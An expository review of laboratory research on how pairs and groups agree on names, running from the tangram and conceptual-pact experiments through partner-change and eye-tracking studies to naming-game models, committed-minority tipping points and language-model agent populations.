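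Real partners also bring associations from outside the game, which the label-free problem deliberately excludes. Two people who share a language might both find it natural for a lit bulb to mean a cat, and then using the bulb would be better than removing the barrier. Or each might find a different code natural, as Hayler and colleagues observed with two language models. None of the theorems helps predict which will happen, because the two codes are equivalent under the game's symmetries.

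## Laboratory studies of two people building shared names

The Bayesian learner described above gives a stranger long descriptions and shortens them as it becomes surer of what the stranger understands. Psychologists had recorded people doing this decades before. In experiments published in 1964 and 1966, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer showed participants four abstract drawings in a set order. Each participant had to describe them so that a partner, working for the experimenters, could put a second set in the same order. Participants described the same few drawings many times. One participant first called a drawing "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", then "the inverted martini glass", then "the martini glass" and finally "the martini" (Clark and Bangerter, 2004, *Changing Ideas about Reference*).

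A speaker who always chose the shortest description that singled out the drawing would have had no reason to change it, because the other drawings stayed the same. Practice or the partner's responses might have made the descriptions shorter. In the 1966 experiment, some participants spoke to a partner who could answer with "uh-huh" or "which one?", while others spoke into a tape recorder for someone to hear later. Descriptions for the live partner fell from an average of ten words to two. Clark and Bangerter report that descriptions for the recorder did not get shorter at all, whereas Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, report only that they shortened less. On either account, practice alone cannot explain the change. Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000), in *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, report that speakers in a similar task from 1977 used more words when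 the listener's responses reached them late.

### The tangram experiment

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs replaced the experimenters' assistant with a second ordinary participant and let both people talk freely. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat on either side of an opaque screen. Each student had cards showing the same 12 tangrams, which are black figures made by rearranging seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to arrange their own cards the same way. After each round the experimenters pointed out any mistakes and reshuffled the cards. Six rounds took about 25 minutes, and the pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

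One director introduced a figure by saying that it "looks like a person who's ice skating", except with two arms out in front. In the second round the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the matcher to object. In the third round the director gave the description as a statement. In the fourth the director stopped mentioning the arms and called the figure "the ice skater", a name the director kept to the end.

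This director needed only one turn per round, which was unusual at the start. Across all pairs, directors averaged 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure in the first round, and 8 words and about one turn in the last. Most of the drop came between the first and second rounds.

Directors also changed their grammar. At first they described what a figure looked like, often with hedges such as "kind of". After the first round, they opened with a definite phrase such as "the person ice skating" 89% of the time, treating the figure as something both partners already knew. Galati and Brennan (2010) note that speakers drop their hedges once the listener has accepted or modified a description.

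Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also found that descriptions got shorter within a round. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each position, as fewer figures remained that the matcher could confuse with the target. In the sixth round, the decline was only 0.4 words per position. They take this as evidence that directors had stopped fitting each description to the remaining figures and were relying on agreed names. The inference is plausible, but descriptions in the sixth round averaged only eight words, so they could not have kept shrinking by 4.6 words per position anyway.

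By the last round, 77% of the definite references only compared the whole figure to something familiar, as in "the ice skater", and 19% contained geometric terms. Two people can accept a comparison as a single idea, but with a geometric description they have to agree on several parts and how they fit together. A pair could still manage without a shared comparison. One pair never came to see a certain figure the same way, so the director called it "your monk and my machine gun".

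### Proposing, amending and accepting a name

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose that uttering a description is only the first step in referring to something. The listener then accepts the description, questions it or changes it. The speaker can repair a description that isn't good enough, and either partner can add a detail or replace it with a different description. The other person then has to accept the new version, and the cycle continues until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the task. The listener can accept by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation move on.

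In one exchange, the director described a figure as a person carrying something, with a shape like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed enthusiastically and used the matcher's description in the next round. Bavelas and colleagues reproduce a transcript from a later experiment. In it, the matcher interrupts a hesitant description of a dancer to suggest "a big fat leg". The director later calls the figure "the dancer with the big fat leg", a name both people contributed to.

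Matchers in the tangram experiment did most of this work in the first round. The percentages below are out of all the tangram figures placed in each round.

| What happened | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher accepted the director's first description unchanged | 18 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
| Matcher asked for more detail | 36 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
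| Matcher added a detail and asked the director to confirm it | 37 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Matcher offered a different description | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that partners try to minimise the total work they both do, from the first attempt at a description to its final acceptance. Older theories assumed that a speaker tries to find the shortest description that will do. The principle of least joint effort explains why speakers often offer descriptions that they know may be inadequate. They may be short of time, or have no idea what the listener will recognise, and a quick attempt followed by a question can take the pair less work than a carefully planned description. It also explains why matchers asked specific questions such as "Putting a shoe on?" when they could have just said "What?". But the principle is hard to test strictly, because counts of words and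 turns leave out the effort of planning a description or working out what it means.

Acceptance is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. A listener who says "okay" may be mistaken or pretending to understand to avoid embarrassment or further work. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs require only that partners believe they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose, and that standard is much lower in small talk than in a task with a right answer.

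### Why overhearers do worse

In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested whether a description's words carry its whole meaning, so that anyone who hears them all understands as well as the matcher. They added a third person, an overhearer, to the tangram task. The overhearer had the same figures and tried to put them in the same order, but could not speak to the director. Overhearers heard every word of the conversation and still placed fewer figures correctly than the matchers did. The director and matcher were also strangers, so the matcher's advantage did not come from already knowing the director.

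The collaborative account attributes the difference to who controls the conversation. A director stops explaining a figure when the matcher accepts the description, whether or not an overhearer has identified the figure. The pair also tend to adopt the first way of seeing the figure that suits them both. An overhearer who sees no fat leg on the dancer cannot ask which shape the others mean, and may still not understand the name when they use it again in the next round. Overhearers may also pay less attention because nobody is waiting for their answer, but the account predicts that even attentive overhearers will have more trouble than matchers.

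Agents that learn from recordings of other people's conversations are in a similar position to an overhearer. A transcript shows them the words that a pair settled on, but they had no chance to ask about them.

### Which words survive

Eight pairs are too few to show which changes in wording are typical. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) ran the tangram task online and analysed 83 pairs in the more controlled version of the task. The director saw one of the 12 figures highlighted and described it in a chat box, and the matcher clicked on a figure. Both then learned whether the choice was right. Each figure was the target once per round for six rounds, making 72 trials. Researchers have since given language models similar tasks.

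As in the spoken version, matchers soon wrote little. In the first round, 75% of them sent at least one message, but in the last only 4% did. Their questions did not clearly prevent mistakes. In the first round, matchers chose wrongly on 20% of the trials where they wrote something and 23% of those where they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Questions may still have helped if matchers asked them mainly about the harder figures. Directors in this version could also learn from the matcher's choices, and they tended to shorten their descriptions after the matcher had chosen correctly.

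Hawkins and colleagues found that directors shortened their descriptions by dropping whole clauses and modifying phrases. If they had forgotten or skipped words at random, the missing words would have been scattered through the sentence. The short labels that remained were mostly content words, such as nouns and adjectives. Words that a director had at first used more for one figure than for the others were also more likely to last, so one would expect "skater" to last longer than "person", since many tangrams look like people.

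Names can also drift before they settle. One director in the 1986 experiment first compared a figure to an angel flying away, with two arms. By the third round, the director called it "the, uh, flying one". In the fourth round the director mentioned the angel again but not the flying, and the final name was "the angel". Successively shortening the first description would not produce this sequence, because "angel" disappeared and then came back.

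Hawkins and colleagues measured such changes by representing each description as a list of numbers, in which words with similar meanings have similar numbers. Over the rounds, each pair's successive descriptions of a figure became more alike, while descriptions from different pairs grew less alike. For example, two pairs might both begin by describing a person with a leg in the air, but one might end with "the ice skater" and the other with "the ballerina". Both names come from the 1986 experiment. Clark and Bangerter list four names that people gave another tangram: "the rice bag", "the whale", "the complacent one" and "the stretched-out stop sign".

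These names are less arbitrary than the codes in the bulb game, because a stranger who hears "the ice skater" can look for a figure that resembles one. The name still depends on the pair, so the stranger may pick the wrong figure.

### Agreement or automatic priming

Partners might converge on the same words without ever agreeing to use them. Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod argued in 2004 that much of the coordination in conversation comes from priming, in which hearing or using a word or a sentence structure makes it easier to produce again. On their account, two people's understanding of the situation becomes more alike as their words and grammar do. Most of this happens automatically, and speakers rarely have to work out what their partner knows.

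Both accounts predict lexical entrainment. Priming better explains why partners also come to use similar grammar, which they have little reason to negotiate. It has more difficulty explaining why people who talk to a tape recorder shorten their descriptions less than people with a live partner, or not at all, even though they hear their own earlier descriptions just as often. It also has difficulty explaining why overhearers understand less than the matcher when both hear the same words. Pickering and Garrod allow for repairs when partners misunderstand each other, so these results count mainly against priming as a complete explanation.

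It is hard to attribute the shortening of names to either account. Priming alone should make a speaker repeat the long description, though Pickering and Garrod add that repeated phrases can become fixed routines. The collaborative account explains why a shorter name becomes acceptable, but it does not require speakers to think about their partner each time they use it. A director might agree on "the ice skater" with the matcher in the first few rounds and afterwards say it from habit.

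In *Lexical entrainment without conceptual pacts?*, Bangerter, Mayor and Knutsen (2020) tested how much convergence in vocabulary depends on agreed names. Some pairs described the same eight cards in every round, while others got eight new cards each time and so could not reuse a name agreed for a particular card. The second group's vocabulary still became less varied, though not as much as the first group's, and savings in effort were inconsistent. When both groups then received unfamiliar cards, the pairs used to new cards coped better. Bangerter and colleagues suggest that pairs learn a general way of looking at the cards, such as treating them all as human figures. If so, part of the usual improvement comes from this general approach rather than from conceptual pacts or simply repeating words.

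They also repeat an objection that the psychologist Boaz Keysar raised in 1997. In the standard task, the name both partners know is also the one the speaker thinks of most easily, so a director who says "the ice skater" may be taking the matcher's knowledge into account or just using the easiest phrase. Speakers reuse their own expressions more than their partner's, which fits the second explanation. Separating the two requires a new partner, for whom the easiest phrase may be useless. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) found that directors return to longer descriptions with new partners.

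### Limits of the task

The experimenters chose figures with no ordinary names, so pairs had to invent names for them. When Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used pictures of six common animals in a pilot study, many directors said "the zebra" or "the bear" from the start. The tangram results are therefore little help in predicting what happens when a pair's private name competes with one that the community already uses. A pair can also remember every name when there are only 12 figures, but might not be able to with a large or changing set.

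Word counts reflect several kinds of learning. In Bangerter and colleagues' task, almost 30% of the talk was about how to do the job, such as which card to describe next. The 1986 counts include phrases like "the fourth one's", which pairs can drop once they have a routine. Some of the fall from 41 words to 8 therefore comes from better organisation rather than shorter names.

The participants were also unusually easy partners, because they wanted the same outcome, kept the same roles throughout and soon found out about their mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues excluded eight pairs from their controlled version for scoring too low, so their results describe pairs who mostly succeeded. The partners were strangers who met for a single short session, so the experiments cannot show whether they would still use a name the next day or after a disagreement about something that mattered to them.

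## Laboratory studies that change the partner or break an agreed name

Researchers test whether speakers keep a name to honour an agreement or just because it is the easiest phrase to use. They let a pair settle on a name, then replace the partner, have a speaker use a different name for no obvious reason, or change the task so that the old name no longer suits it.

### Keeping a name that is too detailed

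Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark published three such experiments in 1996. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) summarises them. Pairs who could not see each other put identical sets of cards, with pictures of ordinary things, in the same order. The four cards of interest showed a shoe, a dog, a car and a fish. At first each was the only one of its kind, so "the fish" was enough. Then the researchers added other shoes, dogs, cars and fish, and people had to say something like "the rainbow fish". Finally the researchers removed the extra cards, and "the fish" was enough again.

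In the first two experiments, people used the same detailed term 46–52% of the time, although they had talked about 11 other objects on average since they last mentioned the target. Someone who always chose the shortest adequate phrase would have gone straight back to "the fish". The researchers counted strictly, so "the big red dog with the tongue hanging out" did not count as the same term if someone left off "hanging out".

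Even for everyday objects, these terms depended largely on the pair. In one of the studies, people in separate conversations had only a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same object.

The experiments also showed that pacts get stronger with use. Some pairs had one round with the extra cards and others had four, and the pairs with four were less likely to return to the short name. Because the experiments compared only these two amounts of practice, they do not establish how many uses a pact needs.

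In the third experiment, people had four rounds with the extra cards and then four without them. For the last four, some kept their partner and others got a new one who had never seen the cards. People with a new partner were more likely to switch from the detailed name to the simple one than people who kept their partner. Both groups had practised the detailed name equally, so habit cannot explain the difference.

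However, speakers may not have worked out in advance what the newcomer knew. Brennan suggests a familiar partner may simply help the speaker remember the old name. The newcomer can also change the speaker's wording. In one exchange, an experienced speaker began to describe "a fish with different colors", and the new partner interrupted with "yeah". From then on the pair said "fish".

Later results on this design are mixed. Castillo (2019), in *The emergence and adaptation of referential conventions in dialogue*, ran two experiments in which people continued with the same partner, a new one or someone who had overheard the first half. In the first, speakers kept their over-detailed descriptions with all three. In the second, which used more pictures, they switched to simple names with a new partner but not with the former overhearer. Speakers can evidently adjust to a newcomer in this task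 but don't always do so, perhaps because an over-detailed description rarely misleads anyone.

### New partners who knew part of the history

With tangrams, a pair's short name may mean nothing to a newcomer, so the speaker has more reason to change it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested how much the newcomer's knowledge matters. A director did six rounds with one matcher and six more with a second, using the same 12 figures. The second matcher spent the first six rounds in one of four places:

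- beside the director, in full view of the figures;
- in the next room, watching the director's figures and listening over a video link, as the director knew;
- in the same room, able to hear everything but unable to see the figures;
- in another room, doing an unrelated task.

Each condition had eight groups of three students. The table compares the last round played with the first matcher to the first round played with the second. Definite phrases here include those without an article, such as "stair climber".

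| Where the second matcher had been | Seconds per round, old → new partner | Director's words per figure, old → new | Definite phrases, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director | 44 → 70 | 9 → 15 | 81% → 86% |
| Watching by video | 55 → 128 | 11 → 23 | 89% → 50% |
| Listening without seeing | 50 → 217 | 10 → 46 | 93% → 18% |
| Elsewhere | 48 → 196 | 8 → 30 | 83% → 10% |

Times and word counts depend partly on how well the new matcher understood, so the opening phrase is better evidence of what the director expected, especially for the first figure, when the new matcher had not yet shown any understanding. When the matcher had been sitting beside them, directors always opened with a definite phrase for that figure.

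Hearing the names without seeing the figures did not help. Directors used more words with these matchers than with newcomers, though the difference in time was too small to be reliable. Someone who has heard "the stair climber" without seeing the figure knows the name but not which figure it refers to.

Matchers who had watched by video had the same information as those who had sat beside the director, but directors were less confident with them. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark argue that common ground requires more than access to the same facts. A director could see that the person at the table was following and take their silence as acceptance, but had no such evidence about the person in the next room. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers ran the video condition at a different university from the others, and the difference in word counts fell just short of statistical significance.

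Directors also had to rebuild their names with complete newcomers almost from the beginning. Their first descriptions averaged 30 words, compared with 41 for the first matcher, but after that the two series of rounds were nearly identical. The Bayesian model with separate beliefs about each partner predicts this partial return to long descriptions. In the transcripts, no director identified a figure and then announced a short name for it to save time later.

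### When a speaker breaks an agreed name

Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, had listeners move unusual objects on the instructions of a speaker who worked for the researchers. The speaker repeatedly used the same name for an object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a new one asked for the object, using either the old name or a new one, such as "the silver pipe". The two speakers, a man and a woman, took turns leaving the room, so the listener had no reason to think that either knew what names the other had used. The researchers tracked where listeners looked and when they touched the object.

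| | Old name: "the shiny cylinder" | New name: "the silver pipe" |
|---|---|---|
| **Original speaker** | Listeners found the object quickly | Listeners took about 286 milliseconds longer than when the new speaker used this name |
| **New speaker** | Listeners found it equally quickly | Listeners showed no clear difficulty |

Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, report the 286-millisecond figure. The extra delay with the original speaker is the main evidence for a broken pact, because the new words, the object and the practice were the same and only the speaker differed. If "the silver pipe" had just been unfamiliar, it should have slowed listeners equally whoever said it. But the original speaker already had a name that worked, so changing it suggested that the speaker meant something else, and listeners did look at more of the other objects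 before finding the right one. The new speaker had not agreed on a name, so using a different one needed no special explanation.

The results for the old name fit the idea less well. Metzing and Brennan found no advantage when the original speaker said "the shiny cylinder", though one might expect the name to work best then if a pact belongs to two particular people. The live speakers also knew when they were breaking their own names, which could have made them hesitate or change their tone. Later experiments with recorded voices found a similar delay, so the speakers' awareness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

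Matthews, Lieven and Tomasello (2010) found a similar pattern in three- to five-year-olds given a version of this task. The children were most confused when the original speaker changed the name, but a change by a new speaker also confused them, and they often objected to it aloud. They seem to have expected everyone to use the old name, especially the person who had used it before.

### The case for precedent without a partner

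Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar argued in 2002 that listeners follow precedent, meaning the way they have heard something named before, without considering who is speaking. In one experiment, listeners heard some instructions from a live speaker and others from a recorded voice through headphones. They found an object about 1,500 milliseconds sooner if they had already heard its name. Whether the live speaker or the recorded voice had introduced the name made a difference of only 50 milliseconds, which could have been due to chance.

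In another experiment by Barr and Keysar, listeners first heard a woman call a car "sportscar" and a flower "carnation" to distinguish them from other cars and flowers. Later they saw only one car and one flower, and heard "car". Listeners who still expected the detailed names should look towards the flower, because "carnation" also starts with "car". Listeners did look towards the flower, and the researchers found no sign that they did so less when the speaker was a man who had just arrived and could not have known the earlier names.

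Shintel and Keysar (2007) tested whether listeners' expectation that a speaker will keep using the same name for an object depends on mutual knowledge. Some listeners watched a video of the speaker naming objects while the speaker sat with them, so both knew that the listener had heard the names. Others watched it alone and had no reason to think the speaker knew. In a second experiment, listeners either watched alone or learned the names by doing the task with the speaker. When the speaker later changed a name, listeners were slower to find the object, but the size of the delay didn't depend on whether the knowledge had been mutual.

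This result counts against the idea that the delay requires an agreement. A listener can expect consistency from a speaker just from observing their habits. But the experiments never replaced the speaker, so they do not show that listeners ignore who is talking. A listener might remember that a particular speaker says "the shiny cylinder" without treating the name as an agreement between them.

In 2007, Edmundo Kronmüller and Barr proposed that listeners respond to a new name for an object in two steps. The existing name first makes the new one harder to accept, whoever says it. Listeners then recover faster if they realise that the speaker never used the old name. In the first experiment, listeners favoured the old name within 300–600 milliseconds regardless of the speaker, while the advantage for a new speaker using a new name appeared only after about 1,500 milliseconds. In a second experiment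 with fewer objects, this advantage appeared at about 900 milliseconds. When listeners also had to remember a string of digits, it did not appear until after 2,400 milliseconds. This delay suggests that taking account of what the speaker knows requires effort.

Brennan and Hanna (2009), in *Partner-Specific Adaptation in Dialog*, rejected the claim that early comprehension has to ignore the partner. They pointed out that the 2007 listeners heard recordings of people they had never met, so they could not have agreed on a name with them. When they reanalysed the 2003 data from live speakers, the difference between speakers appeared earlier, at 600–900 milliseconds.

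The same data contained an effect at 300–600 milliseconds that did not depend on the speaker. Brennan and Hanna discounted it because listeners were not yet looking at the target reliably more than at other objects. Kronmüller and Barr reply that the effect could still show that listeners had begun to interpret the name.

### When partner effects appear

Most of these experiments had few participants, and researchers analysed them using different time windows. Kronmüller and Barr therefore obtained the original eye-tracking data from ten experiments and analysed them together. For each moment, they subtracted the average chance that a listener was looking at each of the other objects from the chance that the listener was looking at the target. They found three effects, shown in the table with times measured from when the speaker began the name.

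| Effect | Timing |
|---|---|
| An old name helps more than a new one, averaged across speakers | Begins at about 200 milliseconds, is reliable by 400 and keeps growing |
| An old name helps more when its original speaker repeats it | Begins at about 200 milliseconds, peaks at 450 and is no longer reliable by 700 |
| A new name is easier when it comes from a new speaker | Begins at about 700 milliseconds, is reliable by 800 and lasts |

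The second effect explains why Metzing and Brennan saw no difference for old names. They measured when listeners first and finally looked at the object, and a brief advantage is easy to miss with those measures.

Kronmüller and Barr also estimated how much of the benefit of precedent depends on the speaker. Let S be the advantage of an old name over a new one when the speaker is the same, and D the advantage when the speaker is different. Their index is

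2S / (S + D) − 1.

The index is 0 if the advantage is the same for both speakers and 1 if it disappears completely with a different speaker. For example, if S is 0.3 and D is 0.1, the index is 0.6/0.4 − 1 = 0.5. In the combined data it averaged 0.55, varying between 0.44 and 0.67 over the course of a trial. Roughly half of the effect therefore depended on the partner, so neither a theory based only on pacts nor one based only on general precedent can explain all of it.

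Even the part of the effect that depends on the speaker may not come from reasoning about what the speaker knows. Kronmüller and Barr attribute the brief early advantage mainly to memory for voices: hearing a familiar voice say a familiar name reminds listeners of the object it went with. The advantage did not weaken when listeners also had to remember digits. In a related experiment by Barr, Jackson and Phillips (2014), listeners identified a person faster when a friend who also knew that person said the name. They benefited just as much when the friend was only quoting a stranger, so the voice seems to have mattered more than whose message it was.

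The later effect is more likely to reflect reasoning about the partner. It weakens when listeners have something else to remember, and it is strongest the first time a speaker breaks an agreed name. After that, listeners may stop expecting the speaker to be consistent.

The timing still doesn't prove that listeners ignore the partner at first. Nearly all the experiments compared old names with new ones and didn't include objects that had never been named. An old name could speed listeners up from the start while a new one takes longer to interpret, whoever says it. In that case, listeners might use what they know about the speaker as soon as they start interpreting the new name. Kronmüller and Barr acknowledge this possibility and recommend adding objects without earlier names as a baseline. Barr and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language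 comprehension*, still describe the role of common ground during comprehension as controversial.

### How pairs revise a name

In the experiments on broken names, the speaker changed a name for no visible reason. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, studied what pairs do when they have a visible reason to change a name. In their first experiment, nine pairs assembled toy animals from odd-shaped pieces, taking turns to give instructions across a barrier. The partners first picked out the pieces they needed without knowing what they would build. One pair called a piece "the wrench" at this stage. The partners then received an unfinished animal body and began adding pieces to it, and that pair started calling the same piece "the leg".

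Pairs were more likely to change an accepted name in the building phase than in the first phase, and more of these changes were abrupt. A pair could start calling the wrench a leg without announcing the change. In all 16 cases where a pair switched to an animal name in this way and then found that the piece did not fit, they went back to the earlier name. They evidently remembered the first pact while using another description, and could return to it without renegotiating.

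Ibarra and Tanenhaus measured agreement only roughly. They counted a name as accepted if a reply such as "okay" or "yeah" followed, and a change as negotiated only if the new word had already appeared in a phrase such as "looks like a leg". Some changes they classed as abrupt may have been prepared in other ways. "The leg" was also easy to understand without an agreement, because both partners could see that they were building an animal. The results may not extend to an equally arbitrary replacement, such as calling the wrench "the spoon".

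In the second experiment, 15 pairs played a sliding-tile puzzle with pictures of animals, some tangrams and some ordinary clip art. Three tiles stayed covered until a player moved them. A pair might have been calling a tangram "the camel" for several turns when a clip-art camel appeared, or the other way round. Before the second animal appeared, 19.6% of references to the first contained a modifier. Afterwards 53.2% did, as in "the real camel" and "the origami camel". When the uncovered animal was of a different kind, descriptions did not get reliably longer, so a second animal of the same kind mattered more than a new picture alone.

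| Picture the pair had already named | Modified before a rival appeared | Modified afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tangram | 31.3% | 69.4% |
| Clip art | 6.7% | 35.8% |

Ibarra and Tanenhaus conclude that people easily break pacts when they need different information, but it may be more accurate to say that these pairs amended the name. They kept "camel", which both already understood, and added just enough to distinguish the two animals. They often modified both names, although they could have kept "the camel" for the clip-art picture and given only the tangram a new name.

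The number of times a pair had used the old name did not reliably affect whether they modified it. Brennan and Clark, by contrast, found that pacts became harder to abandon with use. But their speakers had little reason to change, because "the rainbow fish" still identified the right card and only contained an unnecessary word. In the puzzle, saying "the camel" could have led the partner to move the wrong tile. Repetition may strengthen people's preference for a name, but not enough to keep them using it once it becomes ambiguous.

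The puzzle experiment was also too small to rule out an effect of repetition. Its estimate is compatible with each earlier use reducing the odds of a modifier by about a fifth or increasing them by about a tenth. Ibarra and Tanenhaus show that speakers readily change names when both partners can see why, but they did not measure how quickly listeners understood the revised names, so the change may have slowed listeners.

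Pairs sometimes replace a way of speaking just because they find a better one. Castillo had people describe positions in mazes whose layout encouraged one of two kinds of description. Over three rounds, pairs who talked to each other moved towards the more efficient kind, while people working alone stayed with their first choice. This suggests that a partner's feedback makes it safer to try something new. But in a second maze experiment, Castillo found no significant difference between pairs and individuals, so the benefit of a partner is uncertain.

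### Partners believed to be computers

People also adopt a computer's words, though perhaps for different reasons. Brennan reports two experiments in which students questioned what they thought was a database, typing in one and speaking in the other. The researchers simulated the system's replies. When a student asked what college someone attended, the system might answer that "the school Aida attends is Williams", correcting the student's word without comment. In other cases it first asked whether "college" meant "school".

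| | System used a different word without comment | System asked about the student's word |
|---|---|---|
| **Typed questions** | 37% adopted the system's word | 94% |
| **Spoken questions** | 58% | 88% |

These rates are for the student's first opportunity to mention the same thing again. The first column is more surprising, because the system had understood the original word, so the students had no need to change it. Students adopted the system's word less often after talking about other things, but still did so 59% of the time across both kinds of correction. Priming from the most recent word is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

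Brennan compares the 58% for speech with the 46–52% of cases in which people kept a detailed name with a human partner, and concludes that people adopt a computer's terms at least as often as a person's. The comparison is weak because the tasks differed. With the computer, people adopted a word that the system had substituted for their own, while with the human partner they kept a name already in use.

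Holly Branigan and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2011 by telling participants in a picture-naming game that their partner was either a person or a computer. A script supplied the replies in both cases. Participants repeated the partner's words more often when they believed the partner was a computer, and more often still when the researchers had presented the computer as less capable.

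Justina Ohaeri suggested in 1995 that people adopt a system's terms to avoid errors, because they expect it to be inflexible. Branigan and colleagues' result fits this explanation. Someone who says "school" to a machine may be choosing the only word they trust it to understand, without feeling that the two have agreed on a name. Brennan therefore calls this behaviour "lexical convergence" and keeps "lexical entrainment" for human partners. She advises designers to have a system use only words that it can also recognise, since its users are likely to repeat them.

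## Group experiments on how a convention spreads and is replaced

A speaker who changes partner once brings names from only one earlier pair, but when the members of a group keep changing partners, names from many pairs compete. The group may then adopt one of them or stay divided.

In 1994, Simon Garrod and Gwyneth Doherty compared fixed and changing partners in a maze game. Baronchelli's review *The emergence of consensus* (2018) describes the experiment as a study of a community as opposed to a pair. Partners had to tell each other where they were in the maze, for example by tracing a path or by counting rows and columns. Some people played every game with the same partner, while others changed partners after each game within one small group. The fixed pairs coordinated sooner, but the rotating group ended up better coordinated, with its members describing positions in much the same way.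 One likely reason is that changing partners favors schemes that several people already use, because a scheme that only one partner understands fails with the next.

In a test of partial pooling published in a journal in 2023, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues had each member of a group of four play a repeated reference game with the other three in turn. The names that members used grew more alike as they moved from partner to partner, so the group arrived at shared names even though its members adapted to one partner at a time.

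### When two groups merge

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) set up small laboratory "firms" in which a manager described pictures of offices and an employee had to pick them out quickly. Each firm developed its own shorthand for the pictures. The researchers then merged two firms, so that one manager had to direct employees who had learned different codes.

Performance fell after the merger. The participants had expected the merged firm to do better than it did, and they blamed the drop on the people from the other firm instead of on the clash between the two firms' ways of talking. The drop alone doesn't prove that the old codes got in the way, because a complete novice would also slow a team down. The misplaced blame matters because people who think their new colleagues are incompetent have little reason to renegotiate the names.

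Experience with a convention can help a new pair even if they don't keep that convention. In Mohan and Biro's *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (2026), pairs played a colour-matching game and settled on arbitrary rankings of the colours, which determined what they chose whenever two colours appeared together. When an experienced player was paired with a naive one, they formed a convention faster, but it was not the experienced player's old ranking. The experienced player apparently carried over an understanding of the task, much as Bangerter and colleagues suggested for pairs describing new cards.

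### The naming game, round by round

The naming game reduces this competition to a few rules. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version. Every agent starts with an empty list of names. In each interaction, a speaker and a listener are picked at random. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all other names from their lists. If not, the listener adds the name to its list.

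The following example, with invented names, has four agents.

| Interaction | What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents "dax" and says it to B, who adds it | dax | dax | – | – |
| 2 | C invents "wug" and says it to D, who adds it | dax | dax | wug | wug |
| 3 | B says "dax" to C, who adds it | dax | dax | wug, dax | wug |
| 4 | C says "dax" to A, who knows it; both keep only "dax" | dax | dax | dax | wug |
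| 5 | A says "dax" to D, who adds it | dax | dax | dax | wug, dax |
| 6 | B says "dax" to D, who knows it; both keep only "dax" | dax | dax | dax | dax |

Nothing favoured "dax" at the start. In the fourth interaction C could just as easily have said "wug", and A would then have added it, leaving both names in use. In large populations, agents first accumulate names, then their lists start to overlap, and finally one name quickly takes over. The number of interactions needed grows roughly as N^1.5 for N agents, so a population ten times as large needs about 32 times as many interactions, or about three times as many per agent.

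Experiments usually simplify the game further by having both players choose a name at the same time. Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli ran such a game in 2015, asking people to name a pictured face. Some participants worked out during the game that their partner was changing. Groups where anyone could meet anyone still settled on a single name. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups did not settle on one when each person met only fixed neighbours along a line, or four fixed neighbours in a random network.

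### How a minority can replace a name

In 2018 Centola, Baronchelli and two colleagues tested how firmly a group holds to a name it has adopted. They planted people who used a rival name in every round, whatever their partners did. According to Bin Tareaf (2026), *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, the rest of the group adopted the rival name once the planted members made up between 21 and 25% of the group. Theoretical predictions of this critical share range from 10 to 40%.

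A made-up rule shows why there is a threshold at all. Suppose that in a very large group everyone except the committed members uses whichever of two names most of their last five partners used. If c is the committed share and x is the share of choices that use the new name, the next value of x is

c + (1 − c) × F(x),

where F(x) is the chance that at least three of five partners used the new name. With c = 15%, x creeps up to about 20% and stops. With c = 20%, each convert makes the next conversion more likely, and x climbs to 100%. Five percentage points of extra commitment therefore separate a minor nuisance from a complete takeover.

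Real groups may differ from laboratory groups in what they risk by changing a convention. In the laboratory, changing the name of a face leads only to a few mismatches. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, note estimates that changing gender conventions in company leadership takes 30–40% of a group, and others that 0.3% of a population was enough to trigger a linguistic or social change.

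### Language models in the same game

Flint Ashery and colleagues had groups of language-model agents play the naming game. In the main experiment, each group had 24 agents running the same model, with ten letters as the possible names. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt gave the rules, its last five interactions and its score. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a population. The letters were listed in random order for every agent in every interaction.

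Groups converged on one letter with each of the four models tested (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The whole group took about 15 rounds to converge with three of the models, and longer with Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed from model to model. Agents' initial preferences explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with "A", and "A" always won. But one letter still won more often than the others when first choices were balanced, an effect Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

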